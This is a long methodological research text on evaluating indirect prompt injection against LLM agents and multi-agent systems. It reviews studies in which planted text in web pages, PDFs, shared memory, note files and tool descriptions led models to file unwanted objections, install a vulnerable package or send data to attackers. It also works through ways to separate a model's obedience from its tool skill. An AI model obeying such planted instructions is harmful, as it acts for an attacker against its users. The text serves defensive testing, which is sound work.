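The study comprises 950 runs with five models, 764 using text sources and 186 using PDF documents or audio transcripts. In the two-agent runs with web pages and no defences, the canary passed through all four stages in all 8 runs with GPT-4o-mini and all 8 with DeepSeek Chat v3. GPT-5-mini copied it into memory in 3 of 20 runs, and all three ended with the canary in an outgoing call. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never copied it into memory in 20 runs each. A tester who recorded only the final action would have learned that the attack failed against the Claude models, but not that the canary disappeared when the first agent wrote its summary.

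The results also depended on where the injected text entered. The table gives successful attacks out of all attacked runs without defences. The last row covers injections that instructed the agent to obtain higher permissions and then take the forbidden action.

| Entry point or attack | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already in memory | 12/12 | 0/24 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
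| Web page, then shared memory | 8/8 | 8/8 | 3/20 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Tool result read by a single agent | 8/8 | 8/8 | 0/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |
| Order to raise permissions first | 0/28 | 1/28 | 1/36 | 0/20 | 0/20 |

DeepSeek's overall success rate of 25% is an average of these rows, which are near either 0% or 100%, so it would change if the tester ran a different number of trials in each. Wang suggests that DeepSeek trusts stored memory less than live tool results. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the two-agent runs the second DeepSeek agent also received the text from memory, and the attack succeeded every time.

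Wang reports that the planted text reached the model in all "764 attacked runs", but 256 of those were clean control runs with nothing planted, which leaves 508 attacked runs. The claim is also wrong for GPT-5-mini's 18 PDF runs, because the model never called the tool for reading PDFs. That explains its 0% success rate there, which Wang excludes from the rest of the PDF analysis.

Several of the paper's broader claims rest on three runs per condition, as Wang acknowledges. One is that Claude stops injections when it writes to memory but not when it reads from it. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the summary and Claude Haiku read it, Haiku carried out the injected order in 2 of 3 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 21% to 94%. But in 40 other runs, the two Claude models read planted text that was already in memory and never acted on it. The difference may be due to something about GPT-4o-mini's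 summaries or to chance. The claim that invisible text in a PDF is at least as dangerous as visible text also has little support. DeepSeek obeyed both in every run, while GPT-4o-mini obeyed the invisible text in 1 of 3 runs and the visible text in none.

The larger groups of runs are less informative than their size suggests. Wang used one type of task and set the temperature to zero, so 24 runs with the same planted text are close to 24 repeats of one case.

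Tracking by stage can also show where a defence has to act. A filter that checks what agents write to memory can't stop text that was there before the run began. But Wang's results for such a filter are inconsistent. With the filter on, attacks through shared memory succeeded in every text run but failed in all 12 PDF runs.

### What a canary can miss

A summary can leave out the canary but keep the instruction. Suppose agent 1 tells its four peers that "purchasing wants this supplier rejected and an objection filed" but omits the reference number that serves as the canary. The order has reached them all, but a program that searches for the canary will find nothing. A summary can also drop the order and keep its slant, for example by saying that the inspection "raised serious doubts". In Wang's runs with Claude, the missing canary shows only that the string did not enter memory. Someone would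 have to read the summaries, or have another model judge them, to establish that they were harmless.

Wang also used the canary to decide whether an attack had succeeded. This rule would count a report sent to the attacker without the string as a failure. A legitimate report that quoted the string would count as a success, as would a refusal that included it in an outgoing message. Wang checked 22 successful runs by hand and found no refusals, but the table above contains 49 successes. In the supplier example, the tester avoids these errors by scoring the objection itself, whether or not the canary appears.

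The canary can also reach an agent that doesn't follow the order. When GPT-4o-mini played both agents and the planted text was visible in a PDF, the canary reached the second agent in all three runs, but that agent never followed the order. When DeepSeek wrote the summary instead, the second agent, still GPT-4o-mini, followed the order in all three runs. Wang suspects that DeepSeek copied the order word for word while GPT-4o-mini paraphrased it into something weaker, but did not confirm this.

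Testers can also compare the number of outgoing calls with the number in clean runs, which does not depend on the string. GPT-4o-mini sent an average of 1.26 reports in runs where the attack succeeded and 0.57 in clean runs. A tester who checks only that the user's report arrived can easily miss the extra calls, because the agent often sent that report too. Influence that changes a peer's vote without quoted words or extra tool calls is harder to trace and requires control runs to detect.

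### Actions that come later

An agent may obey an instruction many steps after reading it. In Wang's successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini, the model usually acted one step after it received the injected text and never took more than two. DeepSeek mostly acted within two or three steps, but in some runs it finished the user's task first and then carried out the attacker's instruction, up to 12 steps after reading it. A tester who stopped each run after five steps, or as soon as the user's task was complete, would have recorded some of these attacks as failures.

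Memory can extend the delay between an injection and its effect well beyond a single task. *Who Is Your Agent Serving? (2026)* points out that text injected in an attack through memory may take effect in a later interaction.

One example is a 16-day experiment by the startup Emergence AI, which built eight simulated towns with ten agents in each, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. The agents worked, voted, made tools and remembered past events. Seven towns each used a single model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and the eighth used a mixture. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, a Bloomberg report (Barkley, 2026), counts only seven towns, apparently leaving out the mixed one.

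Between days 4 and 7, the researchers sent the agents three waves of malicious messages. The first contained a link from an unknown sender, and the second a similar link that seemed to come from another resident. The third contained the instructions in the message itself, so the agents did not have to open anything. The town running on Grok 4.3 had already collapsed because its agents ran out of energy, which left seven towns to attack.

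In all seven, agents recognised the threat and warned others. Some kept interacting with the malicious content anyway, and a few saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. About 46 hours after the attack ended, one agent tried to open the malicious link again. Techno-Science, a science news site, reports that the agent accessed the address, so the two accounts differ on whether the visit succeeded. Either way, a check made just after the attack would have missed it.

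Another reason to measure belief more than once is that the agents' reactions to a false claim changed over time. On day 10, the researchers showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator, which warned that humans were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems. Agents in every town began to act on the claim without first checking it. Agents in the DeepSeek town published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, and those in the Claude town did so after two days.

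Emergence ran each town only once, so the experiment shows that delayed action can happen but not how often. The towns also involved many more model calls than a short deliberation would. There were more than 850,000 in total, or roughly 700 per agent per day and about 1,300 per agent in 46 hours. An agent does nothing between calls, so the number of later calls in which it might retrieve the text is a better guide to the risk than the number of hours.

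### How long to watch a run

A tester can look for delayed effects without running a simulation for two weeks. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface (2026)*, which studies malicious group members, has the agents complete ten tasks before the one that counts and update their shared memory after each. It uses 100 such sequences for each of three sets of questions. The researchers choose one wrong answer to each final question in advance and use it for every type of attack. This distinguishes the attacker's answer from other mistakes, but the group may still give that answer by chance, so the tester also needs to run sequences without an attack.

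A quicker method is to start with the injected text already in memory. *Hidden in Memory (2026)* built 200 test workspaces, each with a user request, task files and a memory file containing the attacker's goal. The request is related to that goal in only some of the workspaces. Comparing these with the rest can show whether a stored instruction has an effect only when the user asks for a related task.

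This method measures how often agents act on a stored instruction, but not how often they would have stored it. The tester needs a separate set of runs for that, and can then multiply the two rates. If agent 1 saved the instruction in 10% of runs, and later agents acted on saved instructions 30% of the time, about 3% of attacks would lead to a delayed action through memory. The estimate is less accurate the more the text the tester puts in memory differs from what agents write there. Wang's runs with GPT-4o-mini suggest that a paraphrase and an exact copy can have very different effects.

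The label "delivered, no attempt by the end of round 3" is safer than "ignored" because it includes how long the tester watched. "Ignored" is justified only when the text can no longer reach any agent and the agent has neither attempted the action nor reacted to the text. The tester still has reason to keep watching after an agent gives a warning, because agents in the simulated towns warned their neighbours and some still followed the malicious content.

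In the supplier example, the tester leaves agent 1's tools switched on after the final vote until it stops making calls. If the company then deletes the agents' contexts and keeps no notes, the passage can no longer affect them and the tester can close the run. If the agents save notes about suppliers, the tester reads the notes for any version of the order, with or without the canary. The tester then gives a new task, such as deciding whether to renew the supplier's contract, to an agent that can access those notes, and checks whether it files an objection.

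## Allowing for differences in tool-use reliability between models

Suppose the company in the supplier example must choose between two models for agent 1 and wants the one that better resists the passage in the inspection report. Comparing their attack success rates can give the wrong answer, because those rates also depend on how reliably each model uses tools. A model that seldom opens the report will seldom read the passage, and one that garbles its tool calls will seldom file the objection, so either would look robust even if it had not resisted the attack.

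### Low success rates among weak models

Debenedetti and colleagues encountered this problem in 2024 when they ran AgentDojo on ten models. The models that solved more of the users' tasks were generally easier to attack. Their explanation was that weak models often fail at the attacker's task even when the injection has worked. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | User tasks solved, no attack | User tasks solved under attack | Attack success rate |
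|---|---|---|---|
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |

Across all ten models, the correlation between tasks solved without an attack and the attack success rate is about 0.73. But skill can't be the only cause, because Claude 3 Opus solved almost as many tasks as GPT-4o, yet attacks on it succeeded about a quarter as often.

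The table also gives some reason to doubt the explanation for the weakest models. An agent that tried to follow the injected order and failed would probably fail at some of its user's tasks as well. Command-R+ and GPT-3.5 Turbo solved about as many tasks under attack as without one, so the order may have had little effect on them, or they may never have read it. This is only weak evidence, because the attack told the agent to do the attacker's task first and then return to the user's, so an agent could have tried, failed and carried on. Debenedetti and colleagues published every conversation from their tests, so anyone could count the failed attempts.

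### Leaving out invalid outputs

InjecAgent removes one part of the problem, because its tests begin after the agent has fetched the planted text. Garbled outputs remain, which is why Zhan and colleagues computed one success rate over all outputs (ASR-all) and another over only the valid ones (ASR-valid). They called an output invalid if it departed from the required format, repeated the tool call that had already fetched the text, or had no real content. The valid rate is the share of outputs that remain, so:

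ASR-valid = ASR-all ÷ valid rate

Their main results use ASR-valid and cover only agents with a valid rate above 50%.

However, using ASR-valid to compare how readily models obey assumes that an agent would have obeyed as often in its invalid runs as in its valid ones. Suppose a model has a valid rate of 50% and an ASR-valid of 30%, which makes its ASR-all 15%. The true figure could be anywhere from 15%, if it would have obeyed in none of its invalid runs, to 65% (15 + 50), if it would have obeyed in all of them.

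Two-step attacks that steal data show how many failures can go uncounted when a success rate excludes invalid outputs. Qwen-1.8B, a small model, retrieved the user's data in 35.1% of cases, and its reported success rate for the second step, sending the data to the attacker, was 82.6%. The product of these rates is 29%, but the reported rate for the whole attack is 17.6%. For GPT-4, the same calculation gives 31.9%, which matches the reported rate. The most likely reason for the small model's gap is that many of its second-step outputs were invalid, so they were excluded from the 82.6% but still prevented the attack from succeeding.

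One result in InjecAgent goes against AgentDojo's pattern. Besides the prompted GPT-4 described earlier, Zhan and colleagues tested a version trained for tool calls. The trained version produced valid outputs more often, but attacks succeeded against it in only 6.6% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the prompted one. A model can therefore be better at using tools without being more likely to obey attackers.

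### Orders that an agent accepts but does not carry out

A recent model can also accept an order without acting on it. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the files where coding agents keep notes between sessions. The user asked only for a search algorithm, but one instruction, in a file of project preferences, told the agent to install an old version of a software package with known security flaws. Claude Haiku 4.5 installed the package in all ten trials, Claude Opus 4.7 in nine, GPT-5.5 in eight and GPT-5.2 in none.

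GPT-5.2's 0% is by far the lowest figure of the four models, but Gadgil and colleagues attribute it to a limited ability to execute the command and warn against reading it as a sign of better security. They do so because GPT-5.2 treated the instruction as legitimate. In one case it copied the instruction into a file that the agent loads automatically in every session, and told the user to install the package.

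Their explanation also needs testing, because GPT-5.2 did sometimes install the package. In longer experiments that combined this attack with a different one, it did so in one of ten trials in two of the four sequences. It evidently could run the command and may have preferred, out of mild caution, to leave such changes to the user. A direct request from the user to install the same version would help to separate the two explanations, because if GPT-5.2 complied every time, inability could not explain the zero.

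The comparison can also be distorted if the action the attacker wants has already been done. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the attack in a later session, its success rate against Haiku fell from 80% to 10% because the agent saw that the package was already there. The rate for GPT-5.5 fell by the same amount, though neither model had become more resistant. In the supplier example, the tester has to clear the purchasing department's records before each run, or agent 1 might file no objection because one already exists.

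Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) make a similar claim about small models in *When the Manual Lies*. They tested attacks on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. The attacker hides an order in a tool's description, which enters the agent's context before the agent calls any tool. Across eight models and 32 test cases, the average attack success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o.

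Qwen3 32B carried out only 15% of the attacks that involved running commands. Liu and colleagues write that smaller models sometimes "failed safely" because they could not follow the complex instructions the attack required. But in the same category of tests, Qwen3 32B completed 99% of its users' requests. It also carried out 96% of the attacks that misused files, compared with 64% for Claude 4 Sonnet, which Liu and colleagues count among the more capable models. Inability may still explain the 15%, since the attackers' commands could have been harder than the users' requests. Testing the model on the same commands from an attacker and from a user would show whether it does.

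The published figures also need some caution. Qwen3 32B has a completion rate of 0.99 in three of the six categories. A rate that rounds to 0.99 requires at least 67 runs, so three categories would take more than 200, but Liu and colleagues report only 160 runs per model. The figures therefore can't be simple shares of those runs.

Skill can also lower the success rate. Some DeepSeek and Claude agents in the same study carried out the attack, noticed that the outcome conflicted with the user's goal, and undid the damage. A check of only the files' final state could miss such an attack. In the supplier example, an objection that agent 1 files and later withdraws should still count as a completed action, with a note that the agent reversed it.

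### Whether abler models are easier to attack

More capable models may have higher attack success rates because they use tools more skillfully, even if they are no more likely to obey an attacker. Several studies instead claim that greater capability makes models more susceptible, usually arguing that a model trained to follow instructions carefully will also follow an attacker's.

Take a model that always receives the injected order, attempts the action in 40% of runs and completes half of its attempts. The attack success rate is 20%. Its successor has a rate of 30%. Any of the following could be true of the successor:

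| Change | Attempts | Attempts completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| More obedient, equally skilled | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Equally obedient, more skilled | 40% | 75% | 30% |
| Less obedient, much more skilled | 30% | 100% | 30% |

The attack succeeds more often in all three cases, even though the model in the last case has become harder to persuade. A tester who records only the success rate cannot tell the cases apart.

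Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report evidence for the claim in *MCPTox*. They hid orders in tool descriptions, as Liu and colleagues did, and ran 1,348 test cases with 20 model settings. As in InjecAgent, they counted successes only among valid outputs. The highest success rate was 72.8%, for o1-mini. The Qwen3 models came in four sizes and could run with or without extended written reasoning before acting.

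| Qwen3 model | Success rate, reasoning off | Success rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning raised the rate by 22 to 35 points at every size, but size itself had no similarly strong and consistent effect. The 14-billion-parameter model did better than the 8-billion one, and the largest did better than the 32-billion one. Wang and colleagues base their claim about size only on a comparison of the 8-billion and 32-billion models.

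It is also unclear what the reasoning changed. An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the hidden order by calling a legitimate tool with the right details. Runs in which the agent called the attacker's own tool instead counted as failures, and they made up 18.9% of all failures. If that share held across all settings, where the average success rate was 36.5%, they would be about 12% of valid runs. Wang and colleagues regard the agents in these runs as manipulated. Some may have been, and reasoning could have helped similar agents choose the right tool without making them more obedient. But in one type of attack, the user asked what time it was and the attacker's tool was described as telling the time, so agents that called that tool may just have been trying to answer the user.

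A robot-control study comes closer to separating skill from obedience. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, gave coding agents control of a simulated robot arm and 36 tasks that could end in harm. Some were innocent requests that were dangerous in the particular scene, such as wiping electronics with a wet cloth. Others were malicious requests from the user, and the rest were injections in emails, software updates and similar material. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the overall rate of harmful outcomes rose from 72% at low reasoning effort to 94% at high effort. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

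| Reasoning effort | Innocent requests | Malicious requests | Injections | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12/17 | 4/8 | 10/11 | 26/36 |
| Medium | 13/17 | 5/8 | 9/11 | 27/36 |
| High | 16/17 | 7/7 | 10/11 | 33/35 |

Injections succeeded in ten of eleven tasks at both low and high reasoning effort, so they contributed nothing to the rise. The study therefore gives no evidence that more reasoning makes an agent more likely to follow planted text.

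Sun and Zhang had people label each run as a harmful outcome, a refusal or a failed attempt. They found no refusals at any level of effort, so every run that did not end in harm was a failed attempt. If the labels are right, Astra was equally willing throughout and only became better at using the arm, which could explain what changed in the tasks other than the injections. Effort may have made no difference to the injections because some of them needed little skill with the arm, since changing a number in a configuration file counted as success.

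However, these labels include no category for an agent that reads the injected instruction, ignores it and does its user's task. Such a run would have had to count as a failed attempt or a refusal, so one or two of the eleven injections at each level may have failed because the agent ignored them. With so few tasks, a single run also changes the rate by nine percentage points.

The largest comparison found no sign that more capable models are more vulnerable. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between these rates and the models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, was −0.31. More capable models were therefore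 slightly harder to attack, but the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). With 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so a modest effect in the other direction is still possible.

Each attempt began with a ready-made conversation in which the planted text had just arrived, so a model could not look safe just because it failed to find the text. Differences in skill still affected the ranking, however, because in most scenarios the attacker also had to make the agent conceal what it had done. Among attempts in which Claude Opus 4.5 performed the harmful action, 23.7% also met the other criteria, compared with 41.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The published success rates are 0.5% for Opus and 1.3% for Haiku, which makes Haiku look more than two and a half times as vulnerable. Dividing these rates by the shares that met the other criteria suggests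 that Opus performed the action in about 2.1% of attempts and Haiku in about 3.1%, which would make Haiku about one and a half times as vulnerable on actions alone.

A science test is also a poor measure of skill with tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on it, but their attack success rates were 8.5% and 4.8%. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its robustness more than its general ability does. They switched off reasoning for most of the models, which would hide any effect like the one in MCPTox. In a further test with 2,449 attacks that had worked in the competition, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded slightly less often with reasoning (30%) than without it (35%), the opposite of the Qwen3 result.

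The evidence doesn't support a general rule that more capable models are easier to attack. The studies may disagree because skill matters most when some models find the attacker's task hard, as the weakest ones in AgentDojo probably did. Once every model can perform the action, the remaining differences would come mainly from how readily each one obeys the injected instructions. None of these studies establishes this explanation, because none of the comparisons measured how well the models could perform the attacker's action when a user requested it.

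### Two models that change places

The tester in the supplier example now makes 200 attacked runs with model B as agent 1 and compares them with the earlier 200 runs of model A.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs | 200 | 200 |
| Passage delivered | 190 | 120 |
| Attempts to file the objection | 76 | 72 |
| Objections filed | 72 | 36 |
| Attack success rate | 36% | 18% |
| Attempt rate given delivery | 40% | 60% |
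| Share of attempts completed | 95% | 50% |

By the attack success rate, model B is twice as safe. But once the passage has reached the agent, model B tries to obey it in 60% of runs and model A in only 40%. Because the success rate is the product of three rates, the ratio between the models also splits into three:

36/18 = (95/60) × (40/60) × (94.7/50) = 1.58 × 0.67 × 1.89 = 2

Model A receives the passage 1.58 times as often as model B and completes its attempts 1.89 times as often. Together, these differences outweigh the fact that it is less likely to obey.

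The 120 runs in which the passage reached model B are not a random sample of its 200 runs, since an agent may open the report mainly when it already doubts the supplier. If model B had opened the report every time, its attempt rate might have been much lower than 60%, so we can't yet conclude that it is the more obedient of the two models.

The tester can work out how much this could matter by considering the two extremes. If none of the undelivered runs would have led to an attempt, the rate over all runs is the number of attempts divided by 200. If all of them would have, the tester adds the undelivered runs to the attempts first:

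lowest rate = attempts ÷ all runs

highest rate = (attempts + undelivered runs) ÷ all runs

For model A, this gives a range from 76/200 = 38% to (76 + 10)/200 = 43%. For model B, the range is from 72/200 = 36% to (72 + 80)/200 = 76%. The ranges overlap, so these runs alone do not establish which model is more obedient.

Suppose model A's true rate is 40%, which would mean 80 attempts in 200 runs. Model B already has 72 attempts, so to be the less obedient model it would have to make fewer than 8 in its 80 undelivered runs. That is a rate below 10%, compared with 60% in its delivered runs. Such a large difference is possible but would need a good explanation.

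The log can narrow the range. Suppose that in 50 of the 80 undelivered runs model B tried to open the report but garbled the call, while in the other 30 it never tried. Garbled calls may be mostly random, in which case the 50 runs should resemble the delivered ones and would have produced about 30 attempts. The outcome is then completely unknown only for the 30 runs in which model B never tried to open the report. The lowest rate becomes (72 + 30)/200 = 51% and the highest (72 + 30 + 30)/200 = 66%, both well above model A's range. This narrower range is not justified if model B garbles its calls mostly in long or confusing runs and its obedience also differs in those runs.

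### Forced delivery

Forced delivery is a more direct solution. The tester writes the start of the conversation in advance, including a correct call to open the report and the result, and lets the model continue from there, so no runs are missing. Suppose that, in 200 new runs each, model A attempts to file the objection in 82 (41%) and model B in 108 (54%). Model B is still more obedient, but by 13 points instead of 20. Its 54% also implies an attempt rate of about 45% in runs where it would not have received the report by itself, since (108 − 72)/80 = 45%. Model B was therefore somewhat more obedient in the runs where it did receive the report by itself, but the difference is far too small to reverse the order of the two models.

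The ready-made start can influence the results. It should present the report as a tool result, because a model may treat the same words differently when they come from the user, and in Fisher's trials they came from the user. The start also contains a tool call that the model did not write, and a model with poor tool skills could copy its format and make fewer errors than usual. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that attacks on coding agents succeeded less often in their competition partly because the ready-made conversations, which came from real coding sessions, resembled the material in the models' safety training.

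The main limitation is that forced delivery removes a real part of the risk. If the company uses model B and it reads the report in only 60% of cases, the passage cannot influence it directly in the others. Forced delivery answers the question of how the model responds to the passage, and runs in which the model chooses its own tool calls answer the question of how often the attack would succeed in practice. The company needs both answers. (A model that leaves 40% of its inspection reports unread has other drawbacks, of course.)

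### Asking for the same action openly

Forced delivery does not address model B's failed attempts. To find out whether model B lacks the skill to file an objection or abandons the attempt, the tester runs a competence test, in which the user asks agent 1 to file an objection to the supplier. The test uses the same tool and the same report without the passage, and the request comes at the same point in the conversation. Suppose model A files the objection in 95 of 100 such runs and model B in 52. These rates are close to the shares of attempts that each model completed under attack, 95% and 50%, so model B's failures under attack evidently reflect poor skill at filing objections.

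If a model filed 95 of 100 objections when the user asked but completed only half of its attempts under attack, lack of skill with the tool probably wouldn't explain the difference. The model might be abandoning the action halfway, or the injected passage might leave out a detail that the user's request included. The tester should therefore include exactly the same details in the user's request as in the passage.

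The test is also useful when the tester can see only completed actions. With forced delivery, model B would file objections in about 27% of attacked runs, half of the 54% in which it makes an attempt. Dividing this by its competence gives an estimate of how often it tried:

27% ÷ 52% = 52%

This is close to the true 54%. The estimate becomes unstable when competence is low, because a small error in the denominator then changes it a lot. For a model that succeeds in only 3% of competence tests, the estimate would be nearly useless.

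General tool-use scores are a weaker substitute, because the attacker's tasks may be easier or harder than the tasks those scores cover. AgentDojo reports how many user tasks a model solves, and *When the Manual Lies* reports how many user requests it completes. The tester could instead choose an attacker's action that every model being compared can complete nearly every time. This makes the attack success rates easier to compare, but it leaves out complex attacks, where the more capable models may be the greater danger.

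A capable model can also fail a competence test by refusing a user's harmful request, such as sending a password to a stranger. The tester should count such refusals separately from failed calls. Refusals are unlikely to matter for agent 1, because filing an objection is harmless.

### Malformed calls

The attempt rate includes actions that fail, so the tester needs a rule for when a garbled output counts as an attempt. In the supplier example, an output counts if it names the objection tool and this supplier, even if a missing bracket or a wrong field prevents the program from running it. Several failed calls in one run count as one attempt, because otherwise a model that keeps retrying would look more obedient than one that succeeds the first time.

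The tester has to save the model's raw output for this, since a program may discard anything it cannot read as a tool call. Some outputs will remain unclear, such as a fragment that names the tool but no supplier. It is safest to calculate the attempt rate twice, once counting the unclear outputs as attempts and once not. If 6 of model B's 108 forced attempts are unclear, its rate lies between 51% and 54%, so how they are counted hardly matters. If 60 are unclear, the rate lies between 24% and 54%, and the tester cannot tell which model is more obedient.

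This rule is better than excluding every invalid output. A garbled objection call is evidence that the model was acting on the passage, and excluding it would discard some of the most informative runs. But an output with no recognisable content isn't evidence either way, so it should be counted separately.

Another option is to repair invalid calls or force the model to write its calls in a valid format. This reduces failures but may also change how the model behaves. The two versions of GPT-4 in InjecAgent, one prompted and one trained for tool calls, differed both in how readily they followed injected instructions and in how often their output was valid. A tester who changes the format should therefore repeat the control runs in the new format.

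### Outcomes that need no tool

A model can vote or report a private probability without making a tool call. With forced delivery, the tester can compare the vote shifts of models A and B without allowing for garbled objections, though each model must still state its vote in a form the program can read. Votes are also the more important outcome of a deliberation.

However, a model's response to an instruction to say something may not predict its response to an instruction to do something. *Bad Memory* includes an attack that needed no tool, which instructed the model to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. GPT-5.2, which had never installed the package in the single-session trials, recommended the card in four of ten. That fits the view that its lack of installations overstated its resistance. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which had installed the package every time,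 recommended the card only once, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had installed it nine times, never recommended the card. The contrast has several possible causes, since the two instructions were in different files and one was an advertisement. It is still a good reason to measure both votes and attempts.

Differences in reading ability can also affect votes. A weak model may miss or misunderstand an instruction buried in a long report and vote as if it were not there. To check for this, the tester can ask the model privately, after the vote, whether the report contained any requests to its reader. A model that cannot find the instruction probably did not resist it. A model that does find it may still have overlooked it when voting, because the question may have prompted it to look.

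### What to report for each model

For the supplier example, the tester's report puts the following figures side by side.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate when the agent chooses its own tool calls | 36% | 18% |
| Passage delivered in those runs | 95% | 60% |
| Attempt rate given delivery | 40% | 60% |
| Possible attempt rate over all 200 runs | 38–43% | 36–76% |
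| Attempt rate with forced delivery | 41% | 54% |
| Objections filed at the user's request | 95% | 52% |

If the company cares only about false objections in the coming weeks, and nothing in its system changes, model B is the safer choice. But its advantage comes entirely from its mistakes in using tools, which an update could fix. Suppose the next version of model B opens the report and files objections as reliably as model A, but is no better at resisting the passage. The attack would then succeed in about 95% × 54% × 94.7% = 49% of runs, up from 18%. The company could not have predicted this increase from the attack success rate alone.

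## Following the effect from one agent to the group's decision

A passage that makes agent 1 more likely to vote "reject" may not change the outcome for the supplier, because agent 1 has only one vote in five. It could also get the supplier rejected without changing agent 1's vote, if agent 1 mentions the doubts the passage raised and its colleagues act on them. A tester who looks only at final decisions can't tell whether the passage changed agent 1's vote or its colleagues' votes.

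### Direct, peer and group effects

The direct effect of an injection is the change in the exposed agent's vote, belief or actions. The peer effect is the change in the other agents caused by what the exposed agent tells them. The group effect is the change in the combined decision. In the supplier example, agent 1 votes "reject" in 30% of clean runs and 50% of attacked runs, so the direct effect is 20 percentage points. The peer effect is the shift in the votes of agents 2 to 5, and the group effect is the change in how often "reject" wins.

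The direct effect is easiest to measure in round 1, before agent 1 has read any replies. By round 3, its vote may also reflect how the others responded to its earlier messages. Agents 2 to 5 cast their round-1 votes before reading anything from agent 1, so those votes are a useful check. If they differ between attacked and clean runs by more than chance would explain, the runs differ in something besides the passage.

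Ni and Zou found, both in free debates and with scripted peers, that agents that give in can still represent the premise of their earlier answer. A change in the peers' votes may therefore overstate the change in their beliefs.

### Replacing the exposed agent's messages

The passage can reach agents 2 to 5 only through agent 1's messages, so the difference between their votes in attacked and clean runs is the peer effect. In a system with shared memory, agents could also read the passage directly, and this comparison would combine the effect of doing so with the effect of agent 1's messages. The comparison also does not show how much of the group effect comes from agent 1's vote and how much from its arguments. To find out, the tester replays the discussion with a control version of agent 1's message.

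1. Run the discussion once with the attacked report and once with the control report, and save every message.
2. Return to the point in the attacked run just before the peers read agent 1's first message, and substitute the message from the control run.
3. Let the peers respond afresh and continue to the final vote.
4. Repeat the replay without substituting anything, and compare the peers' votes in the two kinds of replay.

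The fourth step is necessary because a replay can turn out differently by chance. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) uses this design to study agents that play social-deduction games. The researchers saved each game at the start of every day, then replayed the day with one player's statements reworded. They reused the stored responses up to the first reworded statement and generated new ones from there. To measure chance variation, they also replayed each day twice for each player without rewording.

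Agent 1 speaks again in round 2, and by then its recorded message may not fit the conversation. The tester can avoid this by running two live copies of agent 1, one with the attacked report and one with the control report. Both read the peers' messages, but the program shows the peers only one copy's messages and counts only one copy's vote. The tester can then let the attacked copy vote while the control copy speaks, or the reverse. (A copy that votes without speaking will sometimes read replies to things it never said, so this method isn't perfect either.)

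A narrower version measures how one message affects the agent that receives it. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) calls this a message rerun. The researchers keep the task and the earlier conversation fixed and measure how the message changes the receiving agent's score for each possible answer. This isolates the immediate effect but leaves out anything that agent later tells others.

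The deletion test described earlier is simpler than replacing a message, but its results are harder to interpret. If agents 1 and 2 both say that the inspection went badly, deleting only one of their messages may change little, even though the two together decided the vote. *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026) therefore also deletes whole groups of messages. According to the paper, such replays can show that removing the text changes the decision at that point, but not how the agent reasoned or whether every deleted message was necessary.

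Agents also adopt one another's answers when nobody has planted anything. To account for this, *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives one of three agents an extra passage and measures how often agents that disagreed with it adopt its answer. It compares this rate with how often agents adopt the answer of an agent without the passage. In a control test with a true passage, Llama-3.3-70B agents adopted the informed agent's answer 58% of the time and an uninformed agent's answer 36% of the time. The 22-point difference estimates the passage's influence, but it is based on only 38 transitions between turns, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −11 to +53 points.

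### A shift that shrinks along a chain

*Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* gives the best evidence that injected opinion can weaken as it passes from agent to agent. The study covers 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns, 31 about legislators and one about a mayor. For each case, an agent gave its stance on the recall on a seven-point scale, its confidence and a reason. The researchers rescaled the stances to run from −1 to +1. Every agent received the same official evidence from Wikipedia and the politicians' Facebook pages. The injected text was ten genuine comments from the social network Threads, most of which favoured recall.

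The agents worked in chains of three. The second agent read the first one's stance, confidence and reason, and the third read the second's. The chains used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in nine arrangements: the six possible orders of the three models, and three with copies of a single model. The researchers compared chains in which only the first agent saw the comments with matched chains in which nobody did.

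| Position in the chain | Shift from comments for recall | Shift from comments against recall |
|---|---|---|
| First (saw the comments) | +0.171 | −0.066 |
| Second | +0.105 | −0.058 |
| Third | +0.078 | −0.047 |

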